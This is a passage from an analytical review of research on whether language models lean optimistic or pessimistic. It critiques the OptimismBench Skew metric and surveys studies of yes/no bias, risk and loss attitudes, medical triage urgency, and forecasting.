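Suppose a model's underlying estimate of success is *s*, and it adds the same tilt *t* to every answer. It will give success a probability of *s* + *t* and failure a probability of 100 − *s* + *t*. The Skew is then 2*t*, regardless of *s*. The tilt cancels out of the average in the last column of the table, which equals *s*. If the model is also pessimistic and moves some points from success to failure, the Skew does not change.

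Lopsided optimism could still affect the score. A model that overrated successes but judged failures correctly would get a positive Skew, as it should, but so would a model that overrated failures and judged successes correctly.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, uses the same arithmetic for a different purpose. For each moral dilemma, Huang asks a model whether it approves of a proposed action and, separately, whether it opposes that action. In OptimismBench's terms, Huang treats P(good) − P(bad) as the model's stance and P(good) − (100 − P(bad)), which is the Skew, as the effect of the question's form. Huang and the OptimismBench team therefore interpret the Skew differently, and the algebra supports Huang's interpretation.

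This is also why the warning could not have worked as a test. A model that followed it perfectly might lower its estimate of success by five points and raise its estimate of failure by five, which would leave their sum, and therefore the Skew, unchanged.

Cho and Koshiyama partly concede the point. They write that GPT-5.4-mini's positive score comes from inflating both answers rather than from optimism, and they describe the Skew as a measure of internal consistency. They still divide the models into optimists and pessimists in their abstract and conclusions.

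### The lean that remains

For six models, an appendix separately reports the average answers to questions about good outcomes and about bad outcomes, based on a smaller set of five runs. With these averages, we can remove each model's general tendency to say yes or no and see whether any pessimism or optimism remains.

| Model | Average P(good) | Average P(bad) | Skew | Average chance of a good outcome, tilt cancelled |
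|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

The Skew scores cover a range of about 21 points, but the estimates in the last column cover only five. Sonnet, one of the two "pessimists", does rate bad outcomes as more likely than good ones. So do Haiku and Gemini Pro, which the paper counts as optimists, and by a slightly wider margin. (For GPT-5.4-mini the paper elsewhere gives 56.7% and 56.4%, which makes little difference. It gives no such figures for Opus 4.6.)

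These differences are too small to rank the models by optimism. Cho and Koshiyama give no margins of error for the averages, and cancelling the tilt assumes that it affects both questions equally. They dropped answers of exactly 50 and reviewed the wording of any scenario where the sum of the two answers missed 100 by more than 20 points on average. Some of the strongest tilts may therefore be missing.

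Even a clear lean toward predicting bad outcomes would not prove pessimism here, because nobody knows what share of the people in these invented scenarios would succeed. In one, a person has exercised at home three times a week for two weeks and has an unpredictable schedule. A model that puts the chance of keeping it up at 47% is too optimistic if 30% of such people do, and too pessimistic if 60% do.

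Cho and Koshiyama describe Sonnet as nearly accurate about risks but too pessimistic about opportunities, because it gave bad outcomes an average probability of 48.9%, close to 50%, and good outcomes only 43.4%. But 50% is just the estimate someone would give if they knew nothing about the scenario, not the true frequency of either outcome.

Another problem is that OptimismBench usually forms the bad outcome by adding "not" to the good one, as in "passes the exam" and "does not pass the exam". A model that treats negated statements differently will seem to lean toward good or bad outcomes because of the grammar alone. A better test would include scenarios in which the plain statement is the bad one, such as "the roof leaks" and "the roof does not leak". A pessimistic model should overrate both the failed exam and the leak, whereas a model that is reacting to negation should make the same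 error for the failed exam and the dry roof.

### Cautious advice and important risks

In a small pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama applied the same formula to two other tasks, and the results seemed to reverse. Six of the seven models were "cautious" when they gave recommendations, with scores from −13 to −70, and all seven were "optimistic" when they judged how important opportunities and risks were, with scores from +16 to +42. They conclude that a model can lean in opposite directions when it estimates a probability and when it gives advice.

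For the recommendations, the models rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. For example, a council might approve a plan for bike lanes as it stands or postpone it for further study. A cautious adviser might rate approval at 20 and postponement at 80, which gives a Skew of zero because the ratings sum to 100. Llama 3.3-70B's Skew of −69.6 means that its two ratings summed to only about 30 on average, so it recommended neither option strongly. That may be sensible, since the council could also amend the plan. Unlike passing and not passing an exam, the two options don't cover every possibility, so their ratings need not sum to 100.

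The same problem affects the importance scores. If a model rates both the opportunity and the risk 70 out of 100, its score is +40, even though it treated them alike. A positive score shows only that the two ratings were high in total, not that models rate opportunities as more significant than risks, as the paper says. An appendix includes a prompt for a different version of this task, in which the model lists the three most important factors and labels each as positive or negative. That version could reveal a preference for good or bad news, but the paper's scores come from the 0–100 ratings. The paper does not report the separate averages for either task, so readers cannot work out which way the models lean, the way they can for the probabilities.

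### Do models prefer "no"?

Nearly all the OptimismBench models rate both statements too highly, which amounts to a tilt toward "yes". Several experiments with yes/no questions have instead reported a preference for "no". If that preference were general, a model would seem pessimistic when asked "Will the treatment work?" and reassuring when asked "Will it cause harm?"

People filling in surveys tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which researchers call acquiescence. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models for it on nine classification tasks using legal texts. In the neutral version of each task, the model chose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause. Other versions asked the model whether the clause was valid, whether it agreed that the clause was valid, or whether it disagreed.

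In English, replacing the choice between labels with a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second label by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models also said "no" to the "disagree" questions more often than they had chosen the second label. Braun concludes that the models prefer the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

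The figures for the "disagree" questions do not support this conclusion. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, which is the first label. The rate of "no" answers should therefore be compared with how often the model chose the first label, and each of the five models said "no" less often than it chose that label. Treating the "agree" and "disagree" versions as paired questions gives the following results for the English texts, rounded to whole percentages.

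| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

Four of the models lean toward "yes" on this pair, and GPT-4o hardly leans either way. In the English data, every model rejected the first label more often in the yes/no versions than in the neutral one. The neutral version always printed that label first, which may have given the label an advantage that the yes/no questions removed.

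*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) provides better evidence of a habit of saying "no". Five models played survey respondents and judged whether 213 news headlines were positive or negative. They said "yes" to 23% of the headlines when asked "Is this headline positive?" and to 41% when asked "Is this headline negative?" These add up to only 64%, so the models said "no" to both questions for many of the headlines.

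Averaged across the two versions, the models called 41% of the headlines positive, almost the same as the 40% they rated positive on a six-point scale. That suggests they preferred the word "no" but didn't lean toward negative judgments. But they still leaned negative when Lu and colleagues replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters K and L, and swapped the letters' meanings halfway through. In that test, the models called only 25% of the headlines positive.

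The same models judged 210 statements about values, such as whether abortion should be legal. They supported 74.5% of the statements when rating them from 0 to 10, but only 60.7% when they had to answer yes or no. Support also fell when they answered with the digits 1 and 0, whichever digit stood for support, so the word "no" cannot be the main cause here. Part of the gap could come from lukewarm support, because Lu and colleagues counted any rating above the midpoint as support, and someone who rates a statement six out of ten might still answer no.

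A larger comparison found that models did not share a tilt toward "yes" or "no". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on reasoning with words such as "probably" and "might". In one question, the model is told that Savir is probably going to be at a party and asked whether it is true that Savir might be there (yes). In another, it is told only that Savir might be there and asked whether this is probable (no). The researchers also asked negated versions, which reverse the correct answers. They measured tilt as a model's accuracy when "yes" is correct minus its accuracy when "no" is correct, so a model that always said "yes" would score +1.

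Scores ranged from −0.66 to +0.84, with fifteen models above zero and fourteen below. Some small models answered "yes" to nearly everything. Hasan and colleagues also took the lower of each model's two accuracies, and only nine of the 29 models did better than chance on that measure. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so current assistants may do better in normal use.

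Three of the models were also in OptimismBench's main results, and all three leaned the opposite way there. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B scored −0.34 and −0.32 on the logic questions, a clear preference for "no", but had positive Skew scores (+13.1 and +6.3) on OptimismBench. Sonnet 4.6 leaned slightly toward "yes" (+0.10) on the logic questions but underestimated the probability of both outcomes on OptimismBench. Of two more models that were only in OptimismBench's language comparison, Gemma 4 31B also changed direction, while Qwen3-32B leaned toward "no" in both studies. A model's lean can therefore depend on the task, so its record on yes/no questions isn't a reliable basis for correcting its probability estimates.

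In the same experiment, Sonnet 4.6 was right 79% of the time when a question asked whether a conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid", but 18% when it asked whether the conclusion was "not correct" or "not valid". Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous question.

### The word, its position and the verdict

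A model may answer "no" because of a bias toward the word itself, toward whichever option comes last, or toward rejecting what the question proposes. Swapping "approve" for "oppose" in the question changes the meaning of the answer but does not separate these causes.

Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas. Huang reversed the question, changed the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, varying each independently to separate their effects. The results are on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible effect.

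With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest overall bias, 0.91 toward "no". Of this, 0.70 came from a preference for the word itself and 0.21 from a preference for the last option. When neutral labels removed both, the model showed no reliable preference for accepting or rejecting the proposal. A user who saw only the yes/no answers could have wrongly concluded that it disapproved of the proposal.

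OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite problem. Its answers to the ordinary paired questions were almost balanced (−0.08), but with neutral labels it favored the affirmative verdict by 0.42. A paired yes/no test would not have detected this preference, which appeared only when Huang also changed the labels.

OptimismBench asks for a percentage rather than a "yes" or "no" or a choice from a list, so the biases toward certain words or options that dominated Sonnet 4.5's answers cannot directly explain the benchmark's scores. A preference for agreeing with the proposed statement could explain them, and so could a habit of writing certain numbers. A model that writes 60 or 65 whenever it is unsure will overestimate the chances of both success and failure. No one appears to have tested how much of the Skew comes from this habit.

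Numerical answers also seem more consistent than yes/no answers. Huang asked the same models to rate each course of action on scales from 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, in many equivalent wordings. The implied ratings typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across wordings, while the bias in the yes/no answers reached 0.9. Yes/no questions may therefore exaggerate the bias in a model's probability estimates.

### Tilt is strongest when the model is unsure

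In Huang's experiment, models gave conflicting answers to the two versions of a question mainly when they were close to undecided. The wording made little difference when they strongly favoured one side of a dilemma. OptimismBench's scenarios all leave the outcome open, and its control questions, which have definite answers, produced no tilt. The benchmark may therefore overstate how much tilt affects everyday questions with well-known answers.

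Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, traced "no" answers more directly to missing knowledge. For each of four models, they sorted questions into those it answered correctly, those it got wrong and those it said it could not answer. They then asked the questions again, both as yes/no questions and as a choice between two full statements with the same meanings. The models' preference for the negative answer was stronger in the yes/no format, and strongest on questions they had said they could not answer. Song and colleagues describe "no" as a shortcut that models take when they lack the knowledge to answer.

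A model's habit of saying "no" when it doesn't know the answer matters for questions about risk, because users often ask them when the answer is hard to find. A model that knows nothing about a particular dam might say "no" to both "Is it safe?" and "Is it likely to fail?", so whether it alarmed or reassured a user who asked only one of these would depend on which one they asked.

Difficult moral choices produce a similar pattern. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, gave eight models 218 scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, a friend is with a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions to put the deer down, and the model must decide whether to tell them to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the model must decide whether to stop them. Choosing to end the deer's suffering in both versions means answering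 "yes" and then "no". Answering "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second.

The share of scenarios with two "no" answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma-3-12B. (Gemini said "yes" to both in another 23%.) The researchers had selected scenarios on which a panel of simulated philosophers disagreed. The average share across the eight models was about 30% in these scenarios and 12% in a sample of those they had rejected. Lee and colleagues attribute the double "no" to omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. But "no" always means doing nothing in their questions, so a preference for the word "no" would give the same result. In either case, the advice can look cautious even though it doesn't depend on what happens to the deer.

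Earlier answers in a conversation can also shift a model's uncertain judgments. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had 12 models review code, moderate comments and judge whether meals were healthy. Each item came either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgments. Responses shifted by an average of 17 percentage points after mostly "no" answers, compared with 11 after mostly "yes" answers, a ratio of 1.52. The overall effect was about twice as large for items the model had been most uncertain about, and five earlier judgments had as much influence as fifty.

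Temkit interprets the result as a general pull toward "no", but the paper's figures cast doubt on that direction. The paper defines a negative score after a "no" history as a move away from "no", and the average score after such histories is negative. In a check of token probabilities on the code questions, two models initially gave "yes" a probability of about 13% or 14%, and that probability rose after "no" histories as well as "yes" ones. The 1.52 ratio compares the sizes of the shifts regardless of direction, so it is not good evidence that models drift toward rejection.

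In a further test, two of the models were asked "Should this code be rejected?" instead of whether it was ready for use. The aim was to find out whether the imbalance came from a tendency to say "no" or a tendency to reject code. With only 21 items per model, the result was inconclusive.

### Reducing the tilt

Some remedies are simple. Song and colleagues found that the preference for "no" generally shrank when they gave the model a relevant text, let it say "I don't know", or had it choose between two statements instead of saying yes or no. Huang let models state a decision in their own words and had another model classify it. Two families of classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the decisions, and the results matched the numerical ratings well. Temkit recommends starting a fresh conversation for each important judgment.

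Asking models to reason has mixed effects. It tended to increase the preference for "no" in the four models Song and colleagues tested, GPT-4o and three small open models. In the newer models Huang tested, substantial reasoning greatly reduced the strongest preferences for one answer, by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict also fell, from 0.42 to 0.22. The two studies' models and tasks differ too much to show whether training models to reason explains the contrasting results.

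A user can ask for the chance of success and the chance of failure in separate conversations, subtract the chance of failure from 100%, and average the result with the chance of success. Answers of 70% for success and 15% for failure give 77.5%. This removes any bias that shifts both answers equally, but it does not remove real pessimism. Detecting that requires questions whose outcomes are known, as in forecasting tournaments.

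## How models rate dangers and losses, and how they choose under risk

Language models often give cautious advice and describe dangers as serious, but neither shows that they overestimate the probability of harm. When researchers asked models how winning or losing money would feel, most rated the feeling of winning as stronger. In gambles with known odds, most models prefer a safe option but show little of the loss aversion found in people. In medical triage, most models choose labels that are too urgent compared with doctors' judgments, yet the same models convey too little urgency when they reply to a patient in conversation.

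### Four meanings of "how risky is it?"

A question about risk can be about how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, how worried someone should be, or whether to take the risk. A model can be accurate about one of these and biased about another.

Suppose a landlord asks a model whether to pay £100 for a boiler inspection. Boilers of this age develop a dangerous fault in 2% of cases, and an undetected fault costs £20,000 on average. Skipping the inspection means an expected loss of 0.02 × £20,000 = £400, so the inspection is worth the money. The model can therefore recommend the inspection even if it estimates the chance of a fault at exactly 2%.

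The inspection is worth its cost whenever the chance of a fault is above 100/20,000, or 0.5%. A model that wrongly put the chance at 20% would recommend the inspection, as would one that correctly put it at 2%, so we can't tell from the advice alone whether a model is pessimistic.

A worry rating is even harder to interpret. A model might answer "8 out of 10" because it assigns a high probability to a fault, because a gas leak can kill, or because people usually write about faulty boilers with alarm.

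### Ratings of gains and losses

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) found that models rated gains as more intense than equal losses. If models had absorbed the human tendency to give bad events more weight, they should have rated the losses as more intense. Marks and Vollberg asked nine post-trained models how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Each sum came in a separate prompt, and each model answered as 30 simulated participants, each an independent series of requests.

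They fitted a curve to the ratings. In simplified form, a gain of *x* pounds gets a rating of β*x*^ρ, where β is the rating for £1 and ρ sets how quickly the rating grows with the amount. Losses have their own β and ρ. With a ρ of 1, a £10 gain would get ten times the rating of a £1 gain. The fitted values of ρ ran from 0.01 to 0.37, so £10 got at most 2.3 times the rating of £1. With the standard human estimate of 0.88, which comes from choices between gambles, £10 would get 7.6 times the rating of £1.

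In eight of the nine models, β was higher for gains than for losses, by between 1.2 and 24.3 points. The gap was widest in Gemini 3 Flash, which rated large gains at about +50 and large losses at about −25. The exception, Llama-3.1-70B, rated losses more strongly than gains for amounts below about £2, and gains more strongly than losses above that.

When people did a version of this rating task, they rated gains and losses about equally. Human loss aversion is clearest in choices, so the contrast between models and people is smaller than it may seem.

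The tendency to rate gains more intensely than losses also depended on the models seeing each amount alone. When Marks and Vollberg had two models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, rate all the amounts in a single list, the ratings became almost proportional to the amounts, with ρ between 0.87 and 0.98. GPT-5-nano no longer rated gains more intensely, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses slightly more intensely. In a second study about rising and falling share prices, both models again rated gains more intensely when they rated each outcome separately, but not when they could see their other ratings. When a model sees only "you win £2", its rating may reflect little more than the emotion usually associated with winning.

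One base model, Llama-3.1-405B, showed the same pattern as most of the post-trained ones. Its fitted ratings averaged +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing £5. If the lean came from the training text, that would explain why it appears both before post-training and across developers, but it is a lean toward good outcomes rather than bad ones. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the models may have picked up the positive slant of written language, which Dodds and colleagues measured in 10 languages. They call the base-model result preliminary because it comes from a single model and an earlier version of the prompts, and they could not repeat it once the provider had withdrawn the model.

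### Little loss aversion in choices

Marks and Vollberg also had the models choose between gambles and sure amounts, and used the choices to estimate λ, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. Estimates for the nine post-trained models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2.25 in the classic human estimate and 1.96 in a recent meta-analysis. In the simple version of the theory, a chooser refuses the earlier coin toss, to win $150 or lose $100, only if λ is above 1.5, so only a model near the top of this range would turn it down.

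Eight of the nine models still avoided risk when a gamble and a sure amount had the same expected value, usually taking the sure amount. When the expected values differed, five models followed them closely, taking the better gamble at least 94% of the time. Two chose much less systematically. GPT-4o-mini, for example, took more than half of the gambles that were worth less than the sure amount.

In nearly every comparison, a formula based on a model's own feeling ratings predicted these choices no better than one based on the money alone. A high rating for winnings therefore does not mean that a model will gamble to get them.

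### Risk aversion without loss aversion

Risk aversion can appear even in choices where nothing can be lost. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) used lottery questions from surveys of about 1,300 people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini each respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked the models to answer as that person. Both models were more risk-averse than the real respondents, though o1-mini came closer. For the Hong Kong and Nanjing samples, both models' answers were further from the real ones when the prompts were in Chinese.

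None of these lotteries involved a loss. In one from Sydney, the respondent could take 8 for certain or a gamble with equal chances of 0.5 and 20. The gamble pays 10.25 on average, but each extra unit of money may matter less than the one before. If the value of a sum is its square root, the gamble has a value of 0.5 × √0.5 + 0.5 × √20 = 2.59, and the sure 8 has a value of √8 = 2.83. Someone with these preferences would take the 8 even if they knew the odds perfectly and had no particular aversion to losses.

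The task also tested how models portray other people, which may differ from what the models themselves would choose or recommend. The prompt's instruction to weigh the expected income against "the potential risks" could have encouraged caution.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) found similar caution in a game where players have to learn the odds. The player looks for food at one of nine locations. Higher-numbered locations offer more food but a higher risk of a predator attack. In the second half of the solo rounds, Llama-3.3-70B chose an average location of 4.26, compared with 4.94 for 764 people. The predator caught the model in 24% of rounds and the people in 33%.

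Despite its caution, the model earned 11.62 points per round, slightly more than the people's 11.40, so calling its choices too pessimistic would be a mistake. Its choices were also easy to change. Describing a risk-averse character in the prompt moved the average location to 3.11, while describing a risk-seeking character moved it to 7.18.

### Gambling more when behind

Prospect theory also predicts that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. This follows from the shape of the value curve rather than from the loss-aversion weight λ. Because a loss of £100 hurts less than twice as much as a loss of £50, a coin toss between losing £100 and losing nothing seems better than a certain loss of £50. λ multiplies both options equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. A model with no loss aversion could therefore still gamble more when it faces losses.

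*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested this prediction with GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two modes of Claude Sonnet 4. In each scenario, the models chose between safe, moderate and risky options with the same expected value. Each scenario appeared twice, once as a chance to gain and once as a chance to limit a loss. The table shows how often the five models together chose the safe option.

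| Scenario | Safe choice, gain version | Safe choice, loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship match | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Trade route dispute | 82% | 88% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

The models' choices fit prospect theory in the match and the two military crises, showed little effect in the merger and the trade dispute, and showed the reverse in the career change. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 only the mathematics, without the stories, the effect disappeared. Payne concludes that the models learned these patterns from the way people write about each kind of situation.

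That explanation is plausible, but the two versions of a story can differ in more than their wording. In the gain version of the match, the score is tied, and in the loss version, the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. Coaches who are that far behind take desperate risks, since a narrow defeat is no better than a heavy one. The models may have been following sensible sporting advice rather than showing a bias. The match produced by far the largest effect in the study, although Payne's abstract reports much larger effects in military scenarios than in civilian ones.

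### The same danger, different decisions

A model may choose cautiously because it rates the danger higher or because it responds more cautiously to the same rating, so researchers have to measure both its ratings and its choices. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models and 100 people fly a simulated drone, assign hospital patients to urgency levels and invest money. For each task, the researchers collected danger ratings from 0 to 100 and decisions, which they sorted into five levels from most cautious to most aggressive. They then estimated the average decision at each danger rating.

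Five of the six models ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks, which involved a drone, patients and money. The exception was Grok 4, which was the most aggressive model with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. As a group, the models fell in a narrow band near the middle of the human range.

This is compatible with the studies in which models were more cautious than people. A model that rates a situation as more dangerous than people do, but acts as people would at that level of danger, will look average in Sun and colleagues' analysis and cautious in a simple comparison of choices. The studies also used different models and tasks.

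These studies only partly separate how models rate danger from how they make decisions. A danger rating is not a probability, and the comparison with people did not check the ratings against a correct answer. In the drone task, the models rated the danger only after the flight, when they had already made their decisions. The triage instructions penalised underestimating a patient's urgency more heavily than overestimating it, so some of the models' caution came from following those instructions.

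An earlier questionnaire study, *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also found a gap between how concerned models are about risks and what they say they would do. It gave models, including GPT-4o and older systems such as Llama 2, a standard psychological scale that asks how risky various activities are and how likely the respondent is to do them. The models expressed far more concern than people about health and moral risks, and they also rated recreational risks such as extreme sports as a serious concern. But their answers about their own behaviour were often less cautious than people's.

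These ratings are closer to alarm than any result in the gambling experiments. They do not show that the models overestimate how often people get hurt, because the scale does not measure probability estimates. The answers about behaviour are also doubtful, because a language model cannot go bungee jumping and does not commit itself to anything by saying it would.

### Estimating a cyberattack

Some researchers use models in place of human experts to estimate risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compared expert and model estimates for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help the attackers, discussed their answers and estimated again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same estimates in the role of five different experts.

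The model's estimates of the probability that each step of an attack would succeed were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, were much further from the experts', at up to 70% lower. Murray and colleagues call the model "conservative" because it predicted less harm than the experts did, whereas a cautious safety engineer would use the word for a model that predicted more.

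These differences multiply, because the total risk is the product of the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance of success, and the damage. If a model agreed with the experts on the chance of success but gave half their estimate for each of the other three, its total would be one eighth of theirs. In the actual comparison, the experts' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

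The model's totals may also have been lower because its answers left out extreme losses. In several of the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues gave the model a baseline with a small chance of very large losses, and it responded with a narrower, more symmetrical range. Leaving out the extreme cases reduces the average even if the typical estimate is right, so the researchers warn that their model-based totals may understate the risk.

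Nobody knows the true figures, so the model may have underestimated the danger or the experts may have overestimated it. Only nine of the 43 invited experts took part, and they assessed a single scenario. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that a model always exaggerates danger when it gives a numerical estimate.

### Medical triage

Triage offers a better standard, because doctors can judge how soon a patient needs care. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected descriptions of medical problems from five public sources, including health conversations, patient messages and Reddit posts. Each case had one of four urgency levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Some cases already had suitable labels, and a panel of 20 emergency physicians judged the others. The correct level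 was clear in 527 cases.

Twelve models each answered every case once by picking a level from the list and once by replying freely to the patient, with another model, GPT-4.1, judging which level the reply conveyed. Half of the clear cases were emergencies, which can't be overrated because they are already at the top of the scale, just as the mildest cases can't be underrated. The table therefore gives the published error rates recalculated as shares of the cases in which each error was possible.

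| Model | Picking a level: too urgent | Picking a level: not urgent enough | Conversation: too urgent | Conversation: not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 8% | 5% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 10% | 10% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 3% | 14% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 7% | 11% | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11% | 19% | 7% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 10% | 9% | 30% |
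| Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | 18% | 5% | 42% |

When asked to pick an urgency level, nine of the twelve models overstated urgency more often than they understated it. In conversation, all twelve understated it more often. When a model's two answers to a case differed, the conversational one was less urgent 91% of the time. In emergencies, the replies often began with softer advice, such as calling a doctor, and only later mentioned the signs that call for an emergency visit. A reader who finished the reply might still have understood the danger, so part of the shift depends on how GPT-4.1 scored these replies. GPT-4.1 agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with each other.

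Some of the apparent overestimation of urgency comes from answers that cluster in the middle of the scale. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B assigned most cases to the level "within 24 to 48 hours", which is too urgent for a mild complaint and not urgent enough for an emergency. Gemini 2.5 Pro leans more clearly toward urgency. It recognised more than 99% of the emergencies but overrated the urgency of about a third of the other cases.

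Doctors already build caution into their judgments, because missing a heart attack is worse than an unnecessary visit. A model that recommends more urgent care than doctors do is therefore overcautious by their standard. It could be overestimating the chance of a heart attack or giving a missed one even more weight than doctors do. AcuityBench records only the recommended level of care, so it cannot distinguish these explanations. The same model shifts toward less urgent care when it writes a conversational reply, which suggests that the form of the answer matters at least as much as any fixed assessment of the danger.

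Psychiatric emergencies produced fewer errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%) one urgency level too low. In these cases, they often recognised that the patient had deteriorated severely but chose the lower level because there was no active suicidal intent or violence.

### Causes of death

Comparing models' estimates with mortality statistics would test more directly whether models overestimate dramatic dangers. The benchmark by Zhou, Wang and colleagues includes a test based on the causes-of-death study by Lichtenstein and colleagues. The newer models were less prone than people to most of the biases in that group of tests, and the researchers did not name this test as an exception. However, the scores measure accuracy, so they do not show whether the models tended to overestimate deaths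 from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide.

No one appears to have asked current models to estimate yearly deaths from a long list of causes and published whether the estimates were too high or too low. A model might recall the American totals, which appear in many documents, so a useful study would also ask about countries, age groups and years for which the figures are harder to find. If news coverage distorts the models' estimates, the errors should be larger for these more obscure figures.

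### Fear in the prompt and inside the model

People who feel afraid tend to judge risks as higher and to avoid them. Researchers have tried to produce a similar effect in models, but they have mostly measured choices rather than risk judgments. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) primed models with an emotion, then had them choose between a sure amount and a lottery. Models primed with fear almost never gambled across the range of lotteries, while those primed with anger gambled even when the lottery was worth less than the sure amount. Emotional context can therefore change what a model chooses, but a model can refuse a lottery without misjudging its odds.

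*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) came closer to testing judgments of danger. It showed photographs of buildings after earthquakes to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images. The model described the damage, then labelled each building safe, restricted or unsafe. It gave too few warnings, labelling only 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings correctly. It did not label any of the 28 other buildings unsafe.

Zhou then looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguished frightening photographs from neutral ones, after removing photographs of disasters or damaged buildings. Adding this pattern while the model assessed the buildings raised the number of unsafe ones it identified to 28 of 37. When Zhou subtracted the pattern, the model labeled no buildings unsafe. Random patterns of the same strength and a pattern for happiness had no reliable effect.

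Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such decisions, separates the ability to tell unsafe buildings from others (*d*′) from the amount of evidence required before giving a warning (*c*). If *H* is the share of unsafe buildings that get a warning and *F* is the share of other buildings that get one, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The fear pattern lowered *c* from 1.35 to −0.16, so the model needed much less evidence to give a warning. It also lowered *d*′ from 1.52 to 1.03, which means that the model became somewhat worse at telling the buildings apart. These figures imply that about 10 of the 28 other buildings now received a false warning. The extra warnings were still useful overall, because the original model had missed so many unsafe buildings.

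When Zhou changed only the first stage, in which the model describes the damage, 94% of the effect still appeared. The pattern therefore seems to have made the model describe worse damage in the same photographs, which then led to more severe labels. This is closer to an exaggerated perception of danger than to a cautious decision about known facts. The result comes from one small model and 65 buildings, and Zhou changed the model's internal activity directly, which an ordinary user cannot do.

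Neither experiment shows whether a worried user gets a higher probability than a calm one. No published test appears to have given models the same facts in calm and in fearful wording and compared the probabilities. Such a test would need facts that fully determine the probability, as in the dice experiment by Harris and colleagues. Otherwise a model could reasonably treat the user's fear as evidence, since people who write in a panic about chest pain may well be more ill than those who mention it in passing.

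## Forecasts of epidemics, prices and returns: alarm or extrapolation?

Researchers can later check a model's forecast of next month's infections or house prices against the real figure, which they could not do with most danger ratings. The largest errors they have found come from models continuing a growth trend after it ends. This error makes epidemic forecasts look alarmist and house price forecasts look optimistic, so an inherited fear of bad outcomes does not explain it well. Most of the models' measles forecasts were too low. Models leaned toward good outcomes when forecasting stock returns and individual people's futures, though researchers have mostly tested older models.

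### Scoring a range of outcomes

A model usually forecasts a quantity by giving several quantiles, which are values that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability. For example, the outcome should fall below the 90th percentile 90% of the time. Researchers often ask for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles.

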